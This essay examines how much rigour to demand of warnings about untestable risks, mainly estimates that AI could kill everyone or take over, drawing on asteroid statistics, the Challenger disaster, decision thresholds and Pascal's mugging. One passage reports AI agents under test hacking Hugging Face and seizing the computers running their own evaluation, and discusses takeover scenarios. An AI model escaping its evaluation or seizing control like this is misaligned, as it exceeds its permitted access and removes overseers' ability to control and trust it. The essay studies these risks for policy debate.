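# How Much Rigour to Demand of Arguments About Untestable Future Risks

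## What is being asked for when someone demands a technical argument

A hard-to-test risk is a possible future harm that nobody can check, by experiment or by waiting, without the harm happening. People who warn of one mostly rely on informal argument, meaning reasoning in ordinary language from premises to a conclusion, with or without numbers. People who doubt the warning often ask for something more technical, such as a probability with a derivation, an exact account of how the harm would come about, or a formal model, meaning a mathematical or computational description from which a conclusion can be calculated. Engineers have had this argument over nuclear reactors, physicists over particle colliders, and astronomers over asteroids. Most of it now concerns artificial intelligence, and it became headline news in autumn 2026.

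That September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that the two companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), backed Coxon on X and put his own probability of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". According to *'AI could kill all humans'* in Financial Express, Hubinger was giving his personal view, not Anthropic's, was referring to future systems, and later said that the risk from current models is low.

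Some people who repeated the figure dropped or changed its time frame. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gives the percentage but no date. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* uses "this decade", while the article uses "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger correctly but then criticised the figure as a forecast for 2030, about six years before his decade ends.

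The most common reply was that nobody could have such a number. Alex Kantrowitz, in the newsletter Big Technology, called the risk "completely unquantifiable" and the percentages guesswork that only looks like mathematics. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complained that lay readers assume a probability has expertise and evidence behind it. Epidemiologists had both during COVID, he wrote, because they could study populations, earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms. In October the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reposted a 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology under the title *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In a new preface, they judged current estimates "no more rigorous" than the old ones. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reported that even Geoffrey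 Hinton, the neural network pioneer, who thinks 10% "not unreasonable", said "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

Then in November Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Christiano co-invented the technique of training AI systems on human feedback, has led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He said there that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals control what happens on Earth, and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition doesn't require extinction, so his estimates and Hubinger's are about different events.

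Christiano's best-known figure, "something like a coin flip", applies only if developers build AI in the quickest and easiest way they can. He expects them to take more care and so hopes the probability is lower, but he still calls the risk exceptionally high under realistic policies. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, as summarised by Zvi Mowshowitz, he put the risk nearer 10% than 1% over the next year, and significantly above 10% if developers go full speed ahead without precautions that would slow them down. The "one in three" from the same interview is his probability that somebody builds superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost everything) within a year if development does not slow, not his probability of takeover.

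The two sides agree on a surprising amount. In the opening minutes of the first lecture, Christiano conceded that he has no quantitative model or reference class from which to estimate the probability of a takeover, and that any number expresses somebody's subjective opinion, which was the critics' own complaint. The critics mostly did not dismiss the danger. Kantrowitz thought it unwise to discount the fears completely, and Gold thought it reasonable to warn the public and explain how things could go wrong. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* scorns people who assign probabilities without any framework for doing so, but also says the warnings should not be laughed off. So the two sides disagree less about whether a derivation exists than about what a person may responsibly claim without one.

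A subjective probability, such as Christiano's coin flip, is a number expressing how strongly someone believes something, whether or not it is based on a frequency. A reference class is the set of past cases from which someone takes a frequency for a new case. A car insurer, for example, might price a driver using the accident record of other drivers in the same city. Takeover and extinction are both usually discussed as existential risks. Joe Carlsmith explained existential risk in a 2022 talk as the risk of an event that could destroy the entire future and all the potential of the human species. Extinction is the clearest example, but a permanent takeover that left survivors could be another.

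### Why some risks are hard to test

Critics mention the lack of precedent more than any other difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay in AI as Normal Technology, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reviews the reference classes that people have proposed for extinction by AI: extinctions of animal species, past transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people at once. They argue that none of these is informative about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it, but grant that this is a matter of degree, since an analyst always picks a reference class partly by intuition. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who points out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 but belonged to several broader classes, including failed negotiations and withdrawals from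 international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction by AI is far less like anything on record than that was. This seems right, but it leaves open how useful a poor reference class is when there is no better one.

In other cases, the experiment is imaginable but nobody would want to run it. Researchers who model the global effects of a large asteroid impact, such as dust that blocks out the sun, have very little data to check their models against. Brian Toon, one of these researchers, wrote that "it is to be hoped that no large-scale terrestrial experiments occur" to expose the theorists' oversights. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) quotes the remark and notes that researchers, unusually, do not wish for more data here. Instead, they use evidence from volcanic eruptions, nuclear weapons tests and the traces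 of old impacts.

The evidence may also come too late for anyone to use. Tetlock's remedy for vague prophecy, as Harford describes it, is to tie a forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Repeating this shows a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy will occur. But if a forecast that everyone will die comes true, nobody will be left to record it. Governments face a milder version of this problem with lesser harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which over 100 independent experts contributed, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench useless measures if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Its evidence is robust for harms from AI-generated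 media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. For risks from capabilities that do not exist yet, researchers rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

### The asteroid comparison

A large asteroid impact is a rare catastrophe whose probability astronomers can derive. Instruments have recorded thousands of small impacts, and physics relates an object's size and speed to its energy. Astronomers can therefore work out how the frequency of impacts falls as size increases, and extend that relation to larger impacts that nobody has seen.

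A second method estimates the impact rate from telescope observations and simulated orbits. Nugent and colleagues simulated five million near-Earth asteroids for 150 years, and three of them hit the Earth. Three hits in 750 million asteroid-years is a probability of four in a billion per asteroid per year. Multiplying this by an estimated 22,800 real asteroids of 140 metres or more gives 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or one impact in about 11,000 years. A sceptic can challenge any step of this calculation. For example, two simulated hits instead of three would have given about 6 × 10⁻⁵, and four would have given 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. *NEOMOD 3* (2024) used a different estimate of the asteroid population and found an average interval of 19,000 to 24,000 years for the same size, and 570,000 to 660,000 years for asteroids wider than a kilometre. The two teams' independent estimates for the smaller size differ by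 a factor of about two, which is respectable for an event that no astronomer has witnessed.

The same figures illustrate a prior, the probability someone gives to a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence. Here, the prior for an impact in a given year is 9.1 × 10⁻⁵. Astronomers have already found roughly half of these asteroids, and none of those found has a meaningful chance of hitting the Earth. When Nugent and colleagues account for this, the probability falls by 38% to 55%. Astronomers can go further with the largest objects, because only about 1,000 near-Earth objects are wider than a kilometre, few enough to find one by one. Physics Today's *the threat from cosmic flotsam* compares doing so to looking both ways before crossing the street.

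The asteroid numbers can still be wrong. Chow and Brown (2025), in *Decameter-sized Earth impactors*, counted 14 objects of roughly ten metres that US government satellites had detected burning up in the atmosphere over 30 years, about one every two years. Estimates from telescope surveys imply one every 20 to 40 years. (The gap in *NEOMOD 3* is smaller, about fourfold.) Chow and Brown tested the leading explanation, that a larger body had recently broken up near the Earth, and found no evidence for it, so the gap remains. But people can work on closing it because both figures measure the same quantity, whereas nobody can compare Hubinger's 10% with a second measurement.

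Narayanan and Kapoor treat asteroids as an exception that does not carry over to AI, because an asteroid is a purely physical system, whereas the unknowns about AI concern technical progress and how people govern it. This is a fair point about how often asteroids hit, but less clearly so about the consequences. Estimates of how many people a very large impact would kill depend on the models that Toon hoped never to see tested, so even for asteroids, only part of the probability of extinction has the kind of derivation that critics ask Hubinger for.

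### Five demands

People who ask "Where is your technical argument?" may want any of several things, and they do not always specify which. For example, the title of Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* could cover every item below.

1. Derive the number. The asker wants to know by what steps someone arrived at 10% and not 1% or 30%. Nugent and colleagues can answer with a multiplication.
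2. Build a formal model. The asker wants the quantities and the rules connecting them on paper, so that the conclusion follows by calculation; the economist Tyler Cowen has called for this in the case of AI. The output need not be a probability.
3. Name the mechanism. This is the "how exactly?" demand. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, mentions a paper in which Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman try to classify the ways AI might kill everyone and describe example scenarios for each class.
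4. Make a testable prediction. The asker wants to hear what will happen, short of the catastrophe, if the warning is correct. Harford notes that smaller losses of money or life are observable and might be informative about larger ones, an idea that forecasters have begun to use.
5. Pass peer review. The asker wants other specialists to have examined the work before anyone relies on it.

Someone can meet one of these demands and fail the rest. Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios describe mechanisms, but no number of scenarios gives a probability. In a Conan Doyle story that Narayanan and Kapoor retell, Sherlock Holmes reasons about which of six plaster busts contains a stolen jewel and puts his chance of catching the burglar at exactly two-thirds. He has a model and a derived number, but no past frequency. Peer review differs from the other four demands because it checks work already done. The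 referees of Nugent and colleagues could check the simulation and the asteroid count. Hubinger did not submit his post to a journal, and it contains no calculation that referees could have checked.

### Four claims

Which demand is reasonable depends on what the other person has claimed. "AI could kill everyone" may mean that the harm is possible, that its probability is not negligible, that its probability is about some figure, such as 10%, or that it is nearly certain. People on both sides confuse these claims. A critic who shows that nobody derived the 10% figure has not shown that the harm is impossible or even unlikely, and a plausible scenario is not evidence for 10% over 1%.

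Someone who claims only that an outcome is possible should be asked for a mechanism, and for a formal model of it where the science allows. In 1942 scientists on the American atomic bomb project wondered whether an explosion might set off a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the atmosphere. The mechanism was definite enough for Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others to calculate whether the reactions could release energy faster than the air would lose it, and they found that the reactions could not. Asking the people who raised the worry for a percentage would not have helped. The question was tractable because one calculation, in physics the scientists largely understood, could settle it, and no one has found such a calculation for AI.

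Somebody who says that the probability is not negligible should offer more than a mechanism, since mechanisms are easy to invent. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of aliens landing on Earth, which is possible and which governments rightly ignore. Some sign that the world is moving along the path described would help, so it is natural to ask for predictions that can fail. Christiano's "high risk" is a claim that the probability is not negligible. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models, and took over the computers running their own evaluation. Christiano argues that the episode followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not come to see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. A doubter can reasonably ask him what he expects to see next, and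 what he would expect to see if he were wrong. The doubter has less reason to insist on a derivation, because one can have good grounds for thinking a probability is higher than one in a thousand without knowing whether it is 2% or 40%.

Someone who claims that the probability is about x, by contrast, can expect to be asked where the figure came from, and Nugent and colleagues explain where theirs did. Hubinger's case is slightly awkward because "greater than 10%" is a floor, not an estimate. He need not say whether he means 12% or 60%, but readers can fairly ask why he set the floor at 10% rather than 1%. If he can offer only considerations he personally finds persuasive, the number is a subjective probability, and readers should take it as a report of what he believes. That report is still informative, as it would be from any well-placed person, but Gold is right that many readers will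 mistake it for a measurement.

Near-certainty is the most demanding of the four claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. The title commits them to the claim that everyone dies if someone builds superhuman AI, but not to the claim that someone will. A single convincing route to disaster is not enough to support this. Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that every way of avoiding disaster would fail, and a critic may ask for a model, or at least a complete argument, that covers them all. The Los Angeles Times article lists several reasons optimists give for thinking disaster can be avoided, including that people notice problems and fix them, as they did with the Y2K computer bug, and that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world. Anyone who holds that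 disaster is nearly certain must rebut every one of these. Someone who puts the probability at 10% doesn't have to rebut any of them, and can even grant that the optimists are probably right.

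## How strong the argument must be for the decision at hand

How much support a warning needs depends partly on what someone wants to do about it. A driver will wear a seat belt against a risk far too small to make them give up driving. A precaution's action threshold is the probability of harm above which the precaution is worth taking.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a disaster has probability p and would cause a loss L. A precaution costs C, whether or not the disaster was coming, and removes a share r of the risk, so that the probability falls from p to (1 − r)p. Without the precaution, the expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) is pL. With it, the expected loss is (1 − r)pL, plus the certain cost C. The precaution is worthwhile when

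C + (1 − r)pL < pL,

which simplifies to

p > C/(rL).

If a precaution costs 0.1% of the value at stake and removes a quarter of the risk, it is worth taking when the probability of disaster, p, is above 0.001/0.25 = 0.004, or 0.4%. Someone who puts p at 1% should therefore want the precaution, even though they are 99% confident that the disaster will not happen. But the threshold rises to 10% if the fraction of the risk removed, r, is only a hundredth. A doubter therefore has as much reason to question the estimate of r as the estimate of p.

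The formula assumes that people can measure the cost and the loss in the same unit, that they want to minimise expected loss, and that they must decide now. Waiting can be better if useful evidence will arrive before the harm does. A reversible precaution is also easier to justify than a permanent one.

### When a better estimate is worth having

Suppose people disagree about whether a risk is 1% or 10%, and the two estimates are equally credible. For the precaution with a threshold of 0.4%, even a perfect derivation of the true figure would not change what anyone does, because both estimates are above the threshold.

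A more drastic precaution might cost 2% of what is at stake (L) and remove half the risk. Its threshold is then 4%, between the two estimates. If the true probability is 10%, the precaution saves 5% of L, for a net gain of 3%. If it is 1%, the precaution saves only 0.5%, for a net loss of 1.5%. The average is a gain of 0.75% of L, so somebody who had to choose immediately should take the precaution. Somebody who could first find out which estimate was right would take it only if the probability was 10%, and would gain 1.5% of L on average. Finding out is therefore worth up to 0.75% of L, more than seven times the cost of the cheaper precaution.

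People can also reject a precaution without settling the estimate if its threshold is 20% and every credible estimate is between 1% and 10%. More precision is worth demanding when credible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold and somebody can supply that precision in time. This test depends on counting only credible estimates, because anyone can stretch a range by naming an extreme number.

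### Accepting a claim and acting on it

Philosophers of science came to a similar idea by asking when a scientist may accept a hypothesis. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner (1953) pointed out that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. He argued that the strength required depends on how bad a mistake would be. People would want high confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient, but less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science, even when they follow convention in choosing a 5% or 1% significance level.

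Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required before accepting that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the question in that form. Bethe and Konopinski's calculation about the atmosphere did not settle the required probability, because the scientists still had to decide how sure they needed to be that the calculation was right.

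Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that the consequences of error matter, but concluded that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of active virus. A physician about to inoculate a child needs more confidence in the batch than a vet about to inoculate a pet monkey, so no single verdict of "accepted" or "rejected" can suit them both. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would give the vet the wrong answer. Jeffrey thought the scientist should report a probability and let the physician and the vet each weigh it against the harm an error would do in their own case.

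The threshold formula requires roughly this division of labour. Under it, a person can refuse to accept that AI will kill everyone, and think it quite unlikely, while still supporting a precaution against it.

Jeffrey admitted that his proposal had serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how probable a hypothesis is on given evidence, and it looks nothing like ordinary science, where textbooks on electrodynamics print Maxwell's equations without a probability attached. Rudner had also objected in advance that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p. Jeffrey replied that the scientist need not accept that hypothesis, but he counted the objection among the weightiest. He also noted that the leading statisticians of his day thought nobody could justify any number for many hypotheses, and that this did not make the reasonable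 degree of belief zero. The same point applies to Kantrowitz's description of AI risk as "completely unquantifiable". If he is right, nobody can derive a figure that shows the risk to be either above or below a given threshold.

Heather Douglas gave a more practical answer to Jeffrey in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She argued that scientists have to weigh the consequences of error long before they have a probability to report. One of her cases is a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, that Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. Pathologists have examined the study's slides of rat liver three times. The original reading found tumours in 20 of 50 female rats on a middling dose, and a 1980 reading for the US Environmental Protection Agency found them in 27. In 1990, seven pathologists working at the request of the paper industry found them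 in 9, after settling their disagreements by majority vote.

Counting borderline growths as cancerous protects public health but risks needless regulation, and counting them as harmless does the reverse. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved the problem, because other liver damage revealed which rats had received higher doses. The reading also affected regulation, which Maine relaxed after the 1990 figures. Any cancer risk calculated from these slides depends on somebody's decision about the borderline cases. People who forecast AI risk make comparable decisions, such as whether to count the Hugging Face hack as a small-scale takeover attempt or as a badly secured test.

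Douglas is right that nobody can report a number free of such choices. But if a forecaster treats doubtful evidence as alarming because the stakes are high, and a government then multiplies the resulting probability by those same stakes, the stakes count twice. It would be safer for the forecaster to say how they handled the doubtful cases and what figure they would have reached if they had handled them differently.

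In a later survey, *Values in Science*, Douglas explains why standards of evidence differ between fields. High-energy physicists can insist on extremely strong evidence because their theories are far from practical use, so withholding acceptance does little harm. A lower standard is often justified for a new drug against a deadly disease that has no treatment. A physicist who expects a warning of disaster to meet the standards of particle physics may be forgetting that waiting for stronger evidence does little harm in particle physics but could do great harm if the warning is right.

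### Price's low bar and the Challenger

The philosopher Huw Price wanted a slogan for risk that would warn people of a mistake, as "correlation is not causation" does. He proposed the title of his paper, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023), meaning that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. He argued that the burden of proof falls mainly on those who want to set the danger aside, who need a much stronger case than those who take it seriously.

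His main example is the Space Shuttle Challenger. The evening before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the booster rockets, warned that freezing weather made it too dangerous to launch. NASA officials were scornful, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, the seals failed, and all seven crew members died.

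The physicist Richard Feynman investigated the space shuttle's reliability for the presidential commission on the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's management put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that management's figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

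Suppose, for illustration, that a delay would have cost 0.05% of the value of the shuttle and its crew and halved the risk. Delay is then worthwhile if the risk is above 1 in 1,000. The engineers' figure is ten times higher than this threshold and the managers' figure a hundred times lower, so the decision depended on who was right. (Both figures are for an ordinary flight, and the cold made this one more dangerous.) Existing flight records were enough to settle this. Feynman cited a study of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 more reasonable for mature designs, and 1 in 1,000 probably unattainable with the technology of the time. NASA argued in one document that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether this meant that the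 probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The managers' estimate was not credible when checked against those records, and the remaining estimates were all above the threshold.

Price grants that people may expect better evidence for an engineer's probability estimate than for one about AI, but he calls this a difference of degree, because the shuttle had not been through large statistical trials either. He understates the difference. The shuttle had flown only a couple of dozen times, but thousands of solid rockets had flown before it, and nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence.

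Price also suggests how low the bar should be. With about 100,000 commercial flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, flying has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. The comparison is odd because one figure is per flight and the other presumably covers the whole development of a technology. It also leaves out the cost of the precaution. If a precaution removes a quarter of a one-in-10-million chance of losing 8 billion people, it saves 200 lives in expectation, which would justify a decent research programme but not shutting down an industry. If the probability is 1%, the same precaution saves 20 million lives in expectation, and much more expensive measures become reasonable. So Price's bar is about right for deciding whether to investigate a danger,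 but far too low for accepting whatever precaution is proposed.

### Pascal's mugging

Acting on a small probability can be reasonable when a lot is at stake. Jeffrey found this reasoning in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates recommends inquiry even though it might never produce knowledge. If knowledge is worth 1,000 times the effort of looking for it, looking is rational even with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The problem is that the formula puts no limit on L, and as L grows, C/(rL) falls towards zero.

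Yudkowsky (2007) named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging*. He noted that a very short description can specify an unimaginably large number, so the size of a promised outcome can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue, *Pascal's mugging*. An unarmed mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return for a wallet worth one happy day. The expected return is 100 happy days for the one Pascal gives up. He can find no flaw in the mathematics, so he hands over the wallet.

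Most people think Pascal is wrong to pay the mugger, and critics of AI warnings sometimes suspect that they are being asked to make the same mistake. Price replies that a practical response has to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, and that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Hubinger's and Christiano's estimates would still exceed a threshold of 0.4% if they were divided by ten, so the cheaper precaution can be justified without astronomical stakes. The comparison with the mugger works only if the probability is tiny. A critic may call the estimates worthless because they lack a derivation, but that does not make the probability tiny. The reply is weaker for Price's own bar of one in 10 million, because there the case for acting does rest on the size of the loss.

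Fixing L beforehand also helps, because Bostrom's mugger names his prize after hearing Pascal's probability and can always name a bigger one. If L covers only people now alive, it has a maximum, so for a given cost and a given reduction in risk the threshold cannot fall below a certain level. That maximum disappears if L includes everyone who might ever live. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger makes his case without magic, using only plausible facts about the long-term future and a minute chance that an everyday action will affect it.

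In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley advise governments not to base catastrophe policy on the interests of far-future people, since doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by those alive today. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Someone who limits L in this way can still support a lot of precaution without having to give the mugger anything.

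### The cost of false alarms

At a probability of 0.4%, the disaster would not have happened in 249 cases out of 250, even without precautions. Taking precautions in those cases was not a mistake, because the formula already includes C in every case. But people can easily leave something out of C. If an unnecessary evacuation makes residents ignore the next order to leave, that future harm belongs in C and raises the threshold. Some precautions also burden people who gain little from them, as AI as Normal Technology points out about restrictions on openly released AI models. Imposing such burdens raises a question of legitimacy as well as arithmetic.

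False alarms also harm the people who raise them. In ten studies with 5,342 participants, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Crying wolf*, found that people are reluctant to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks because they expect others to see them as alarmist and blame them for wasting society's resources if nothing happens. Since the person who warns takes the blame for a false alarm but gets only a share of the benefit from a good warning, some people will probably keep quiet about risks that are well above the threshold. The harm from false alarms is therefore a good reason to ask for more evidence before taking an expensive or disruptive precaution, but not to discourage people from giving warnings.

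### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

The economist Charles Jones has done a fuller version of this calculation for AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models a typical person who divides their income between consumption, c, and spending on reducing the risk, x. At the end of a period of about ten years there is a single chance, δ(x), that everyone dies. The person chooses x to maximise

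u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV,

where u(c) is the benefit of consumption now, V is the value of the life that follows if they survive, and β discounts it for being in the future. They should keep spending until the last dollar buys a reduction in risk worth exactly as much to them as a dollar of consumption. This is the threshold rule again, applied to one dollar at a time.

In his baseline, Jones assumes that the risk is 1% without any spending and that spending can remove at most half of it. Each extra dollar removes less than the one before, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He values a life at $10 million, about what US government agencies use, and gives no weight to future generations. The answers are large because lives are worth so much compared with incomes. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more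 than a year of US GDP per head.

With everything else at its baseline value, the best level of spending depends on the assumed risk as follows.

| Risk if nobody spends anything | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |

Solving Jones's equation gives a threshold risk of about 0.24%, below which even the first dollar is not worth spending.

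Because most of these values are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of them, drawing the risk evenly from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he can't say exactly what the right number is.

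The economist Danial Lashkari discussed the paper at the conference where Jones presented it. His *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* praised its boldness but questioned Jones's comparison with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Covid's deaths and the costs of responding to it were well defined, but it is much less clear what spending on AI risk would buy. Lashkari also pointed out that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect AI development itself. If a precaution slows AI down, its cost should include the benefits that people lose or have to wait for, which Jones's model leaves out.

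Lashkari also raised the possibility of using a range of probabilities instead of one, and choosing the option that does best under the worst probability in the range. This would suit people who think no single number is justified, but it makes the decision depend entirely on how high the range goes. Jeffrey had discussed a similar rule, minimising the largest risk one might face, and thought it too cautious for general use but reasonable in some circumstances that nobody had yet managed to specify.

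Jones's formal model of the decision takes the 1% risk as an input. He chose 1% as a fairly conservative figure after citing a survey of AI researchers whose median answers were 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so it rests on the same kind of subjective judgement that Hubinger's critics object to. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.1% can accept all of Jones's equations and his other baseline values and still want to spend nothing. To change that person's mind, Jones would need an argument about AI, which his model does not contain.

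## Whether the same standard is applied to both sides

Someone who puts the risk from AI at 0.1% can reject every argument for a higher figure by asking for better evidence, and each request may be reasonable in itself. The requests become suspect if that person never asked for equally good evidence before settling on 0.1%. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander called this an isolated demand for rigour, meaning a standard of proof applied to one claim but not to comparable claims that the person accepts.

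### The cattle thief and the Science Czar

Alexander explained the idea on his blog Slate Star Codex, in *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014). He imagined the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, who supposedly said that nobody can step into the same river twice, as a cattle thief in the Old West. Whenever a rancher catches him, Heraclitus argues that nothing keeps its identity over time, so the cow is no longer the one the rancher bought and anybody may take it. He then puts the money from selling the cattle in a bank, and expects the banker to treat him as the same man when he comes back for it.

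Alexander accuses Heraclitus of cheating because he applies his philosophy only when he wants a cow. Alexander doesn't object to the philosophy itself. Heraclitus could live by it and give up property altogether, or he could find it interesting and still respect other people's property.

The essay's second character, the Science Czar, rules on whether research is good enough. Economists bring him a study showing that minimum wages help the economy. Its result would occur by chance less than 5% of the time if there were no effect, but he says the cut-off should be 1%. Five years later they meet it, and he objects that their study only found a correlation. They persuade every country to split in half for a decade and run a randomised trial, which gives the same answer. He then worries that other teams ran similar trials and never published them. Finally, somebody finds a statistically insignificant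 trend in the other direction in six restaurants in Ohio, and the Czar declares the question closed.

A careful statistician might raise any of the Czar's objections, so no single objection shows that he was biased, but the Ohio study does. Alexander contrasts him with the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who doubts the statistical basis of IQ. Alexander doesn't mind this, because Shalizi is just as severe about everything else.

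People also hold policies to different standards. The journalist Matt Yglesias opposed humanitarian air strikes because the money would do more good if spent on preventing malaria. Alexander disputed the figures, but also pointed out that Yglesias presumably supports public television and would never require it to do more good than malaria prevention for the same money.

### Turning the complaint into a procedure

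Alexander advises asking whether people would apply their argument to everything else. This helps readers who can't follow the argument itself. He says someone who knew no statistics could test a statistical case for the truth of the Gospels by checking whether it worked equally well for Mormonism. For demands for rigour about hard-to-test risks, the check has five steps.

1. State the standard in general terms. "Nobody derived Hubinger's 10%" becomes "people should disregard any probability that nobody has derived".
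2. Apply it to the opposite claim, including any claim that the risk is small.
3. Apply it to risks and policies that the asker already accepts.
4. Ask what would satisfy the demand.
5. If somebody supplies that, watch whether the asker then wants something else.

It is easy to forget to apply the same standard to denials, because they often don't look like claims. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the RAND Corporation, calls forecasts of extinction by AI "prophecies", because they all depend on untestable assumptions about how events will unfold. A Los Angeles Times column, *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), quotes him approvingly, but its title is also a prediction that nobody can test in advance. Vermeer and his RAND colleagues had been more careful in their own paper, which studied nuclear weapons, pathogens and manipulation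 of the climate as routes to extinction. They wrote that anyone attempting it would face significant constraints, but that such threats "cannot be ruled out".

The third step depends on doing the first properly. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, told Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All* that biological warfare and possibly nuclear war are real existential risks, which people understand and are already here. He called the AI risk "made-up" and put it on a par with an alien landing. If his standard is that a danger must already exist, nuclear war meets it and superintelligence doesn't yet. If his standard is that somebody must have observed how the danger leads to extinction, nuclear war fails too, since no war has come close to killing everyone. Kaplan may well have a standard that separates the two risks, but "we understand this one" is too vague to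 show what it is.

### Cowen's call for a model

In April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to name the leading paper on existential risk from AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking). He wanted a refereed paper in a leading science journal, with a formal model leading to the conclusion that the risk is fairly high. GPT-4's answer listed a report on malicious uses of AI and a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, with the caveat that neither quite fitted. Cowen concluded, in Marginal Revolution's *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself*, that no such paper existed. People he thought ought to know could not name one either.

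He wanted one mainly because the people he had in mind were so confident. If the chance of catastrophe is 99%, or 80%, or even 30%, he wrote, surely somebody can model its basic mechanics. He also thought that anyone who believed the whole future was at stake should be obsessed with persuading scientists in the form scientists recognise. And he had noticed that Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz, who on almost any other subject gave readers "a fire hose of citations", had none to offer here and made no fuss about it. This last point is itself a charge of uneven standards, a charge that Alexander popularised.

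Soon afterwards, Cowen said on the podcast EconTalk that people can look at many models of COVID and climate change, decide whether they like the assumptions, and see the models tested against data. He said nobody had produced a single such model of AI risk in 20 years of serious discussion.

Cowen follows most of the procedure well. His standard is easy to state generally: people who think a catastrophe is very likely should be able to model it, and others should trust them less if they can't. He named two other risks that meet this standard. He also said what would satisfy him, and his terms were fairly generous. A paper in a lesser journal would do, and even a rejected paper would be worth reading if its authors posted it with the referees' reports. He added that none of this means the claims about extreme risk are wrong.

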